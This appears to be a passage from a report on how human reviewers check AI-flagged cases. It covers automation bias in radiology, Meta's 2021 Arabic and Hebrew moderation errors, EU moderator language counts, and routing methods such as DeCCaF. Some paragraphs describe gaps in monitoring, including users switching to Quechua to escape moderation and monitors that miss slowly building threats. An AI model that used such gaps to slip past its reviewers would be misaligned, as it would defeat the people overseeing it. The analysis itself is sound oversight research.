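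The form was not the only difference, because all six clinicians worked for the same company and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Even so, the contrast suggests that some expert disagreement arises when reviewers have to choose the standard themselves. A company can decide whether its chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, and its reviewers can then apply that rule even if they disagree with it.

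Reviewers can agree with each other without being expert or right. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters agreed substantially about how chatbots had responded to users with signs of psychosis. Clinicians had helped write the criteria, but the researchers leave the use of experts as raters to future work. Criteria like these let other people apply some of the experts' knowledge, along with any mistakes in it. A rule that required a target, means and time before a referral would be easy to apply consistently, but a team that followed it perfectly could still close the account of someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar without telling the police.

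### Does a good AI make the expert unnecessary?

If the AI is usually right, perhaps the company should just follow it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) provides some support for this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Having a physician in the loop therefore seems to have wasted most of what the AI could offer, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

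The mammogram experiment makes it possible to estimate when the objection holds. Let R be the share of cases a reviewer gets right when the AI is right, W the share when it is wrong, and e the AI's error rate. Someone who always follows the AI is right in 1 − e of cases, so the reviewer does better when:

R(1 − e) + We > 1 − e

which gives e > (1 − R) / (1 − R + W)

The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI was right (R = 0.823) and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong (W = 0.455), so they would beat the AI only if it was wrong more than 28% of the time. That threshold is 43% for the moderately experienced and 51% for the inexperienced. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, the AI would be right 70% of the time, the most experienced radiologists about 71% and the least experienced about 62%, so an inexperienced reviewer would make that AI's decisions worse.

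These break-even points are rough. They treat the suggestion as an exact rating that is either right or wrong and count all mistakes equally, although a missed cancer matters more than a rating one step too high. They also assume that R and W stay constant, but people would probably trust an AI less after seeing it fail often.

A common argument is that expertise matters most when the AI is wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues' results support it. The AI's error rate will probably be much higher than usual on escalated cases, because software escalates the cases it should not settle alone. An AI that is right in 99% of all conversations could be wrong in a third of those that reviewers see. The company should therefore measure the error rate on escalated cases before deciding whether it needs experts to review them.

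Reviewers whose queue is full of false alarms have learned to reject flags, so they are unlikely to accept one blindly. A reassuring suggestion is more dangerous, such as a label that reads "probably harmless" or a summary that leaves out the underground station. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers did worst on the cancers the AI hadn't marked.

Without AI, the readers' sensitivity on those cancers was 71%. They had the skill to find most of these cancers but didn't use it when the AI's opinion was available. One remedy is for reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI's suggestion, with a colleague settling any disagreement, though this takes longer. Hiding the suggestion throughout would lose its benefits. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without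 it.

### Which kind of expertise counts?

"Expert" can mean years of service, a formal credential, recent practice, knowledge of the subject, or knowledge of how the AI fails. A job advertisement that requires ten years' experience and a professional licence covers only the first two.

Years of service are some guide to a reviewer's skill. In Chan and colleagues' data, older radiologists were more skilled on average, but skill varied widely among those of similar age. Credentials were a weaker guide, at least among highly qualified people, since skill had little correlation with the rank of a radiologist's medical school. Every radiologist in the data was qualified, so this doesn't show that an unqualified person would do as well.

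Bentley and colleagues' results are more favourable to credentials. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. In the 113 cases where one rater disagreed with the other two, the psychologist was the dissenter only 7 times, compared with about 38 expected if all three had been equally likely to dissent. Doctoral training may help people apply criteria consistently, but the study had only two psychologists, so the result may reflect those two people.

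Recent practice looks like a more promising sign of skill. Radiologists for whom chest X-rays made up a larger share of their work were better at diagnosing pneumonia from them. Practice might improve skill, or hospitals might send more chest X-rays to the radiologists who read them well. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones. Skill in this sense includes effort, so a company that hires excellent chemists but gives them forty seconds per case may lose some of the benefit of their skill.

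Reviewers who know the subject can check an AI's suggestion more easily. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with it when it is wrong. A chemist can judge in seconds whether a pesticide gives off a toxic gas when it burns, while a generalist has to rely on another source. But a reviewer's profession doesn't guarantee the knowledge a case requires. The chemist may know nothing about pest control, and some cases depend on knowing the user's language or local slang.

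Knowledge of how the AI fails is the least studied of the five. Frequent use of AI tools doesn't seem to provide it, since Yu and colleagues found that familiarity with them didn't predict who benefited. General training doesn't guarantee it either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers randomly gave some physicians suggestions without errors and others suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. The physicians given errors showed significantly worse diagnostic reasoning. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial shows that the course didn't eliminate the harm, but not whether it reduced it.

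Reviewers may need more specific knowledge than a course provides, such as which threats a monitor often misses. If a reviewer knows that it often misses threats that build up over several days, she can check the earlier conversations before accepting a low danger score, even in her first week.

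## What goes wrong when a case reaches the wrong reviewer?

A company can employ a reviewer with the right knowledge and still send the case to someone else. Meta may have done this in May 2021, when violence broke out in Jerusalem, Israel and Gaza. Civil society groups complained that its platforms were restricting Palestinians' posts, and that antisemitic posts and posts contributing to violence were increasing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against its moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination. Meta commissioned BSR, a human rights and sustainability consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

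### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

BSR found that, in both Arabic and Hebrew, Meta wrongly removed posts and penalised accounts, and also left up posts that broke its rules. Wrongful removals were more common per user in Arabic, while missed violations seemed to be more common in Hebrew. BSR published no error rates because Meta's data were not reliable enough for detailed disclosure. Nobody knew how many posts in either language broke the rules.

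More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, and the same word can mean different things in different countries. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, gives the example of *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A reviewer who misreads a slogan or an insult in the same way may remove a legitimate post or leave up a threat.

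BSR suspected that Meta had not always sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. It listed this and a higher classifier error rate in Palestinian Arabic as possible causes of the wrongful removals for Meta to investigate, but it did not count how many posts were misrouted. The evidence for a shortage of reviewers is stronger. Meta's staff told BSR that cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days, which the data also showed, and that there were too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to cope.

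The problem with Hebrew was instead that some posts never reached a reviewer, and better routing would have done little for those. Meta had no classifier to find hostile speech in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Hebrew is a more standardised language, spoken mostly in one country, so a post that did reach a reviewer almost certainly reached someone who understood it.

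Meta did have suitable people near the top. According to Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, its crisis centre included regional experts and native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew. But they could correct only the mistakes that reached them, and they started work on 12 May, two days after the fighting escalated.

In one of the worst errors, a worker in Meta's outsourced operations added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while updating it from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's software then hid the hashtag from search results. Many people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier. Anyone following the news from Jerusalem could have caught the mistake, even without fluent Arabic, but the process did not require anyone else to check.

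A wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, which made their other posts harder to find. The strike stayed unless the user appealed. Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so BSR thought it likely that the classifiers had learned to repeat the mistakes of reviewers who didn't understand the dialect.

Misrouting can't explain everything Palestinians experienced. Meta banned praise of designated terrorist organisations, with no exception for praise of their work as a government, and Hamas, a designated organisation, governed Gaza. Even a reviewer from Gaza who applied the rule perfectly would have removed some ordinary political posts. BSR found no sign that Meta intended to discriminate, but concluded that the company's policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

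### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations, and Meta completed some of the simpler ones first. Meta (2022) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and that contractors now had to send proposed keywords to internal experts for approval. It was still assessing whether it could route Arabic posts by dialect. Meta (2024) described that work as ongoing, although it had routed Arabic posts "more appropriately" after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

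The full system started in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis. According to Meta (2025), it detects a post's dialect and prioritizes moderators who are likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors, which is plausible, but it did not publish error rates from before and after the launch.

Routing by dialect may also help least in a crisis. Suppose a platform has 100 Arabic-speaking reviewers, of whom 20 understand Palestinian Arabic well. Those 20 make mistakes on 5% of Palestinian posts and the other 80 on 15%, so the average error rate is 13% if software assigns posts at random. If Palestinian posts normally take up the time of ten reviewers, routing them to those 20 reduces the error rate to 5% without any hiring.

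Now suppose the number of Palestinian posts rises tenfold. They would occupy all 100 reviewers, so the 20 specialists could handle only a fifth of them. If the other reviewers took the rest, the error rate would return to 13%. The platform could instead let the posts wait for a specialist, but then threats would stay up for longer. Meta acknowledged in 2022 that recruiting and training people with the right language skills may take too long in an emergency.

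### Moderators who get unfamiliar dialects

Elswah's research for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, makes BSR's suspicion more credible. In spring 2024, before Meta launched its dialect system, she interviewed six current and former Arabic moderators who worked for contractors in North Africa. Moderators for both Meta and TikTok said they were sent posts from anywhere in the Arab world, whatever their own dialect. One believed most mistakes came from not understanding the language.

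Six moderators' accounts can't establish how common such mistakes were or what happened to Palestinian posts three years earlier. But their accounts are consistent with separate research Elswah cites, which found that people who label Arabic data tend to recognise their own dialect better and confuse dialects they don't know.

The hiring process did little to prevent the problem. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compared moderation in North African Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages. Applicants for Kiswahili moderation jobs had to pass an English test, and interviewers asked them few questions, if any, about their knowledge of the region. New moderators took a dialect test, which they described as easy to pass.

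The moderators then had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day or risk losing income. If a shift leaves seven hours for reviewing, that is 25 to 36 seconds per item. A Moroccan moderator who doesn't know a Libyan word has little time to ask a colleague what it means.

Local rules can help a reviewer who knows the place, but they give other reviewers more chances to make mistakes. TikTok tried to provide more local knowledge by dividing the Middle East and North Africa into three regions, each with its own list of slurs and its own cultural rules. For example, a video from Tunisia or Lebanon could show a woman in short sleeves, but one from the Gulf could not. Moderators who covered more than one region found the rules confusing, and some experienced moderators wrote their own guide for new colleagues. TikTok later merged two of the regions.

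The Quechua moderators could read the posts, but their rules were in Spanish and reflected different cultural norms. Some harmful Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators found no rule to enforce and left the posts up. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review, which would tend to lose these terms.

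Some users in the study posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that Quechua often went unmoderated. They were mostly trying to avoid removals they considered unfair, but a scammer could use the same trick, and so could a chatbot user who switched to a language none of the company's reviewers could read.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators content in their native language. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied, but questioned whether the method would work for a much bigger company. A global platform would need people for hundreds of languages and dialects, many of which produce too few cases to keep even one reviewer busy.

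### How many moderators speak each language?

The European Union requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each of its 24 official languages. The Danish government report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026) compiles the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators.

| Language | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | X |
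|---|---|---|---|
| English | 308 | 1,321 | 1,088 |
| Spanish | 2,961 | 336 | 36 |
| German | 659 | 366 | 43 |
| Polish | 126 | 50 | 0 |
| Danish | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| Estonian | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Irish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The small headcounts are the most informative because they show that cover is missing. Meta's one Maltese speaker is on duty for at most 19% of the week, allowing for leave and training. TikTok's 11 Danish speakers, down from 27 in 2023, are just enough to keep two people on duty at all times if they all work full time.

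Companies can describe gaps in language coverage favourably. TikTok claimed to cover "at least one official language for each of the 27 European Union Member States" (Kroet, 2024), although it had no moderators for Maltese or Irish. Both statements can be true because English is an official language in Malta and Ireland, but a moderator who reads only English can't read a threat written in Maltese.

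TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 and 3,674 in the second half of 2025. It added 64 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, leaving it 41% below the 2024 figure. Drecksler (2026) reports in a newsletter that Meta has gone from about 7,700 moderators to roughly 5,900 since March. If Meta made these cuts evenly across languages, it would lose nearly 700 Spanish moderators and still have more than 2,000, but it could easily lose one of its three Estonian moderators.

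### Why the larger numbers are hard to interpret

A moderator who speaks Danish, Swedish and English may appear three times in the language counts. Snapchat reported 1,430 moderators, but its language counts add up to 1,939. LinkedIn reported 1,460 moderators and 1,460 English speakers, so it apparently counted everyone under English and some of them again under other languages.

Meta seems to have used a different method. Its language counts add up to 7,815, only 111 more than its total of 7,704, so it must have listed most people under only one language. That may be why it reported just 308 English speakers, since many of its other moderators presumably know English too. The difference between Meta's 308 and LinkedIn's 1,460 is therefore probably due more to counting methods than to staffing. X's figures are inconsistent, since it reported 1,088 English speakers but only 1,059 moderators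 in total.

Moderators' fluency is also uncertain. Companies are supposed to count only moderators who have reached B2, the fourth of six levels on the European scale of language ability. But the companies report these figures themselves, and the counts don't show whether a moderator passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or only claimed to speak the language. Even a moderator who has reached B2 might understand a newspaper article but miss a threat in teenage slang.

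The counts also don't include working hours, so someone who reviews Danish posts for a few hours a month counts as much as someone who does so all week. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati concludes that the figures show whether a platform has any Danish-speaking moderators, but not how much moderation they do.

A language can also have many moderators and still not have enough. Meta has more than four times as many Spanish-speaking moderators as German-speaking ones, but they may also have to cover Latin America, where most Spanish speakers live. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares moderator counts at six platforms with estimates of how much people post in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

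Dividing by the number of users doesn't solve the problem, because user counts can also be wrong. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. All eight platforms they examined had problems with the consistency and completeness of their data.

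Error rates for each language would be much more useful than headcounts, but they are not public. The EU's database of individual moderation decisions lacks language-specific data, according to *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million of those decisions. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that EU users complained about, and Facebook reversed 30%. These rates give some indication of how often decisions are wrong, but they cover the whole EU rather than individual languages.

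If TikTok published its reversed decisions by language, and there were far more in Danish than in German, that would suggest a problem with moderation in Danish. It wouldn't prove that reviewers were responsible, because software made 94% of TikTok's removals in the first half of 2026 without human review, and users choose which decisions to contest. To find out whether the reviewers were at fault, TikTok would have to separate human decisions from automated ones and then check a random sample in each language.

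### Why junior analysts see security alerts first

Having junior Tier 1 analysts triage security alerts is economical when nearly all alerts are false alarms, but it lets some of the least experienced people on the team decide which alerts everyone else sees.

Suppose an alert at 2 a.m. shows a payroll server sending a large file to an unfamiliar address abroad. This could be theft or the first night of a new backup service. The analyst may know a lot about how attackers steal data, but she can't know from her training which backup company the payroll department hired last week. If she has seen 20 similar alerts that all turned out to be backups, she will probably close this one too.

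Knowledge of a company's own systems is harder to hire than a language. A Danish speaker can read Danish posts at a new company on the first day. A security analyst who changes companies keeps her knowledge of attacks but has to learn which servers the new company has, who runs them and what they normally do. Her old team loses what she knew about its servers unless she wrote it down.

Analysts also gain experience of real attacks slowly. At the large centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a true attack. An analyst there who triaged 100 alerts a day would see one such alert every 100 working days on average, or about two in her first year. If such alerts arrived independently, she would have a 37% chance of seeing none in her first 100 days. By then she would know harmless alerts very well, having closed about 10,000 of them.

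Sending every alert to a senior analyst would waste the analyst's time and might not help. A senior analyst who had just joined the company would know no more about the payroll department's backups than the junior one. The OpenAI responders who misread their agents' activity in July 2026 had a similar gap in knowledge. For the payroll alert, calling the person who runs the server could help more than ten years of security experience.

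### Why reviewers keep cases they should pass on

A misrouted case can still end well if the reviewer realises that she is the wrong person and passes it on. Her incentives may discourage this. The North African moderators whom Elswah interviewed earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, with a possible bonus of $100 for meeting targets. Their employers measured how many videos they reviewed, how quickly they decided and how accurate they were. If escalating a case takes longer than guessing, a moderator who thinks only of her own pay will escalate when:

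chance she is wrong × chance anyone notices × her penalty for an error > cost to her of escalating

Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 30% chance that she has misunderstood a post. Her employer checks 5% of decisions, and she would lose a $100 bonus if a check found an error. Guessing has an expected cost to her of 0.30 × 0.05 × $100, or $1.50, so she will guess if the time it takes to escalate is worth more than that to her. If she wrongly removes the post, the user is harmed whether or not anyone checks.

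A larger penalty would make guessing less attractive, but it might also make moderators escalate easy cases to protect themselves, which would overload the specialists. The company would address the problem more directly by not counting time spent on escalations against moderators' targets. Some moderators would then escalate cases that are merely tedious, so the company would need to check how many escalations the specialists considered justified.

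Reviewers can also be reluctant to escalate a case for reasons other than money. The junior security analyst may worry about looking foolish if she wakes a senior colleague over a backup. A written rule doesn't remove this reluctance, since hospital staff often fail to escalate even when a patient's early warning score means they should. Some reviewers don't ask for help because they don't realise that they have misunderstood the case, as when a Tunisian reads *qar'a* as "pumpkin" in an Algerian post.

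### Finding the cause of a wrong decision

A manager usually can't tell from a log why a reviewer wrongly closed a case. The reviewer may not have known the language, the local context or the system, or she may have had doubts and kept them to herself. The manager could find out by giving similar cases to comparable reviewers and changing one factor at a time.

| What the manager adds | Likely cause if decisions improve |
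|---|---|
| A translation by someone who speaks the dialect | Missing language |
| A note on the people, places and events mentioned | Missing local context |
| A record of what the system normally does and what has changed | Missing system knowledge |
| Permission to escalate without any effect on targets | Reluctance to escalate |

A one-line note that Al-Aqsa is also a mosque probably would have prevented the #AlAqsa error. A translation would not have, because the worker was dealing with a name. For the payroll alert, the analyst would need the record of recent changes, and a longer course on malware would make little difference.

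The causes can also occur together. If a moderator doesn't know a dialect and is afraid to admit it, permission to escalate would improve her decisions even though the original problem was language. Sometimes none of the four additions will help. The Quechua moderators understood the insults and knew where they came from, but they would have kept leaving them up until somebody changed the rules.

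## How can software match cases to reviewers?

The simplest routing software follows rules written in advance, such as sending cases labelled "chemistry" to the chemists. Such rules are cheap, and an investigator can easily see why a case went where it did. But they depend on the label, so if the monitor had labelled the pesticide conversation "pest control", they would have sent it to a generalist. They also work badly for cases that belong to two categories, such as a chemistry case in Portuguese. A company with a separate queue for every combination of five subjects and ten languages would have 50 queues, and few would have enough cases to occupy even one reviewer.

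### Skills-based routing

Call centres record several skills for each person instead of tying each person to one queue. Skills-based routing then sends each call to someone with the skills it needs, aiming to respond "properly as well as promptly" (Sisselman and Whitt, *Value-Based Routing and Preference-Based Routing in Customer Contact Centers*). In *An Introduction to Skills-Based Routing and its Operational Complexities*, Garnett and Mandelbaum (2000) describe the two decisions the software makes most often. It chooses which waiting case to give a reviewer who becomes free, and which reviewer gets a new case when several are free.

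Specialisation makes waits longer. In the earlier example, three reviewers who could each review any case kept the mean wait to about 4.4 minutes with 12 ten-minute cases an hour. If a third of those cases are about chemistry and go to one chemist, while the rest go to two generalists, the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of 20 minutes for chemistry cases and eight minutes for the others. All three reviewers are still busy 67% of the time, but waits grow because the chemist is sometimes idle while general cases queue, and vice versa.

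Training can recover most of this loss, but how much it recovers depends on which reviewers learn which skills. The table assumes that a free reviewer takes the oldest case they can handle, that a new case goes to whichever suitable reviewer has been idle longest, and that all reviewers work at the same speed.

| Arrangement | Chemistry cases: mean wait | Other cases: mean wait | All cases: mean wait |
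|---|---|---|---|
| All three review everything | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| One chemist and two generalists, no overlap | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| The chemist also takes general cases | 27 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| One generalist also takes chemistry cases | 4.7 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Both of these | 6.6 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

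Letting the chemist help with general cases barely changes the overall wait on its own, and it makes chemistry cases wait longer. The chemist is often busy with a general case when a chemistry case arrives, and nobody else can take it. If one generalist also learns chemistry, the mean wait falls to five minutes, which is close to the result when all three reviewers can take any case, and the other generalist needs no extra training.

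The same pattern holds in larger teams. Wallace and Whitt (2005), in *A Staffing Algorithm for Call Centers with Skill-Based Routing*, found in simulations that a call centre performed almost as well when each agent had two skills, in suitable combinations, as when each had every skill. Mazzuchi and Wallace (2004), in *Analyzing Skill-Based Routing Call Centers Using Discrete-Event Simulation and Design Experiment*, simulated 60 agents handling four types of call, with 15 agents specialising in each type. When agents could handle only their main type, the centre behaved like four small separate ones. When each agent also had a second skill, and the second skills were spread evenly, the centre performed nearly as well as when every agent had all four.

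Having two skills per reviewer helps a lot because reviewers can then help relieve a backlog even in a subject they don't know. If chemistry cases pile up, reviewers who know chemistry and fraud can switch to chemistry, while those who know fraud and self-harm cover the fraud cases.

Both studies assume that an agent with two weeks of experience handles a call as quickly as one with ten years of experience, and they measure waiting times rather than the quality of answers. In an oversight queue, a generalist who has taken a short chemistry course might shorten the wait but fail to recognize an attack. A manager should therefore test people on chemistry cases before adding chemistry to their list of skills.

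### When helping makes the queue worse

A helper who is slower than the expert can also help too often. In one of Garnett and Mandelbaum's examples, a help desk has an expert for its priority customers and a second person for everyone else. The second person can also serve priority customers, but takes two minutes for each instead of the expert's one. Under the obvious rule, the second person helps whenever a priority customer is waiting and the expert is busy.

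This rule failed at 95% of the load that the pair could in principle handle. The expert's colleague spent about three-quarters of her time on priority customers, and the queue of ordinary customers grew for as long as the simulation ran. At 85%, the expert was idle more than a fifth of the time because she was taking customers whom the expert could soon have served in half the time. Both queues stayed under control when she helped only if at least four priority customers were waiting, although this sometimes left her idle while a customer she could serve waited.

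Chen, Dong and Shi, in *A Survey on Skill-Based Routing with Applications to Service Operations Management*, describe a more general rule. When a reviewer becomes free, the software calculates a score for each type of case that is waiting, and the reviewer takes a case of the type with the highest score:

score = importance × number of cases of that type × number this reviewer can finish per hour

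Suppose ten fraud cases and three chemistry cases are waiting, and the company considers a chemistry case six times as important as a fraud case. A reviewer can finish six fraud cases or four chemistry cases an hour. The rule multiplies importance, the number of cases waiting and her hourly rate, which gives 1 × 10 × 6 = 60 for fraud and 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 for chemistry, so she takes a chemistry case. With two more fraud cases waiting, the scores would be equal. If any rule can keep the queues from growing without limit, this one does, and it needs no forecast of how many cases will arrive.

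It does need each reviewer's speed, and it treats speed as the only difference between reviewers. It would therefore rate a reviewer who closes every chemistry case after a glance very highly. Chen and colleagues also discuss adding a penalty for each case that goes to a less suitable reviewer, but someone has to work out how large the penalty should be.

### Estimating who is likely to be right

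Learning to defer is a family of methods in which software estimates who is most likely to decide a case correctly. Older methods passed a case to a person whenever the software's own confidence was low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel criticised this approach in 2018 for ignoring how likely the person is to be right, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). If the software has a 70% chance of being right about a post full of slang, and the only available reviewer has a 60% chance, passing it on makes a mistake more likely. Passing on a case can also help when the software is confident, for example if it has a 95% chance of being right about a chemistry case and a chemist has a 99% chance.

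With one reviewer who has unlimited time, the best rule is simple. The software defers when:

chance the reviewer is right ≥ chance the software is right

With several busy reviewers, choosing the most accurate one for each case no longer works. Suppose reviewers A and B have these chances of deciding correctly:

| Reviewer | Self-harm cases | Fraud cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 85% |

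There are ten self-harm cases and ten fraud cases, and each reviewer can take ten cases in total. A is better at both kinds, so choosing the more accurate reviewer for each case would give A all 20, twice as many as A can take. If A takes the self-harm cases and B the fraud cases, they can expect 9.5 + 8.5 = 18 correct decisions. The reverse assignment yields 9 + 6 = 15, and random assignment yields 16.5 on average.

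A's advantage is 35 percentage points on self-harm but only five on fraud, so A's limited time is much more useful on self-harm. Software that assigns cases one at a time can use up that time on fraud. Suppose it sends each case to the most accurate reviewer who still has room, and the ten fraud cases arrive first. A takes all of them and has no time left for self-harm. This produces 15 correct decisions, fewer than random assignment would.

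### DeCCaF: assigning a whole batch at once

Alves and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, designed a system that avoids this mistake. They call it DeCCaF, for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It works in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that each case is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates the chance that each reviewer would decide that case correctly. It learns from past decisions, using the details of each case and the identity of the reviewer.
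3. An optimisation program considers a whole batch, such as a day's cases, and searches for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions. Each case gets one decider, and nobody gets more than their limit.

Earlier methods for teams generally assumed that every reviewer had judged every past case, which few companies could afford. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's decision per case. It uses a single model for the whole team, so data on one reviewer can improve its estimates for others who make similar mistakes. It also takes each day's workload limits as an input, so a manager can set an absent reviewer's limit to zero without retraining anything.

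Missing a fraud and wrongly rejecting a customer don't do equal harm, so when DeCCaF trains its two models, it gives more weight to cases where a mistake would do more harm. In the main tests, a missed fraud counted about 18 times as much as a wrongful rejection.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate program flagged suspicious applications, as a monitor would. The nine analysts who reviewed them were simulated by a formula that gave each a chance of error depending on the application and the flagging program's score. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst, then divided new alerts among the nine analysts and the classifier, giving each about a tenth.

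The table shows the weighted total of mistakes per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1. The columns differ in how many legitimate applications the flagging program was allowed to flag.

| Who decides | 5% of legitimate applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
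| A separate model for each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF's costs were 15% lower than random assignment's in the first column and 9% lower in the second. The system with a separate model for each analyst did no better than random assignment in the second column. Alves and colleagues also varied the relative cost of the two mistakes, for six settings in all. They found that DeCCaF was significantly better than the separate models in five of them, and they report an average cost reduction of 8.4%.

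They conclude that modelling the team jointly has benefits. That may be true, but the two systems also assign cases differently. The system with separate models sends each case to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity, the method that gave A all the fraud cases in the example above. Some of DeCCaF's advantage could therefore come from considering the whole batch at once. A fairer comparison would use the same assignment step for both systems.

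The comparison with random assignment has a similar problem, because DeCCaF chooses which cases the classifier decides as well as which analyst gets the others. When a missed fraud counted about 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, the model of the analysts was worse than random at ranking how likely they were to be right. DeCCaF still beat random assignment in 22 of 25 tests at the higher alert rate, probably because it chose good cases for the classifier. At the lower rate it did so in 14 of 25, which is no better than chance. A company whose costs fell after installing such a system could therefore easily but mistakenly believe that the system had learned which analysts were good at which cases.

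An AI company using DeCCaF would also have to decide whether to give the classifier any cases, since software is not supposed to settle escalated cases alone. If the company set the classifier's share to zero, DeCCaF would assign cases only to people, but Alves and colleagues did not test that setup.

### Learning what reviewers are good at during the work

DeCCaF needs a record of past decisions before it can start. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, developed a method that starts without one and learns each reviewer's abilities as cases come in. They prove that the best assignment under workload limits has a simple form. Each reviewer has a price, and each case goes to the reviewer with the highest value of:

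chance of being right on this case − price of this reviewer's time

In the example with A and B, subtracting anything between 5 and 35 percentage points from A's scores gives the best result. Subtracting 20 points lowers A's score to 75% on self-harm, which is still above B's 60%, and to 70% on fraud, which is below B's 85%, so self-harm cases go to A and fraud cases go to B.

Nobody knows the right prices in advance, so the software adjusts them as it works. It keeps a running count of how far each reviewer is above their intended share of the cases. The count rises when they get a case, falls when they don't, and never goes below zero. Half of this count is the reviewer's current price. Suppose A and B should each get half of the cases and both counts start at zero:

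- A self-harm case arrives and goes to A. A's count rises by 1 and falls by the intended share of 0.5, so it is now 0.5 and A's price is 25 points.
- A second self-harm case arrives. A scores 95 − 25 = 70 and B scores 60, so A gets it. A's price rises to 50 points.
- A third arrives. A now scores 45, so it goes to B.

Three self-harm cases in a row are enough to send the third to B, the weaker reviewer, even though A might have been free to take it. B has a 40% chance of getting it wrong. A smaller adjustment would keep sending self-harm cases to A for longer, but would let A's workload move further from the target. Wu and colleagues found that assigning cases in batches of 100 modestly reduced errors, but cases then have to wait for the batch to fill.

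After each decision, the software receives feedback on whether the decision was right and updates its estimate for that reviewer. The workload targets also help, because they keep cases going to every reviewer, which provides new evidence for the estimates.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, dividing the work between two deciders in the main experiments. Its error rate was lower than that of random assignment on all eight, by between 0.6 and 10.7 percentage points. One test used two programs that look for tumours in images of tissue. They were trained on images from different hospitals, and each was right 69% of the time. Assigning the images at random would give an error rate of 31%, but the method reduced it to about 23% by learning which images suited which program. The programs' overall scores alone would not have shown that it mattered which program got which image.

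Only one test included a person. A volunteer and an image-recognition program identified objects in noisy pictures, and assigning each picture to one or the other based on its noise level reduced errors by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The test used 200 pictures, each repeated ten times. The person's answers came from an existing dataset, so the test couldn't account for a reviewer getting tired, improving with practice or objecting to the work they receive.

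### Scarce data and unfamiliar cases

None of these studies let software route live cases to people at work, although hospitals have run clinical trials of who should receive an alert. In DeCCaF's tests, the simulated analysts' mistakes followed a formula based on information available to the software. Real reviewers also make mistakes for reasons the database doesn't record. For example, a Tunisian moderator may misread Algerian slang, and software can't learn to avoid this if nobody has recorded the moderator's dialect or the post's.

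DeCCaF also had far more data than most specialist queues could supply. If five chemists share 14 cases a week, each reviews fewer than three, and it would take about 20 years to collect 2,900 decisions from each of them. Accuracy is hard to estimate from a much smaller record. A chemist who was right on 17 of 20 cases scored 85%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. If software sends cases to this chemist rather than to a colleague who was right on 15 of 20, it may be choosing between them based on chance.

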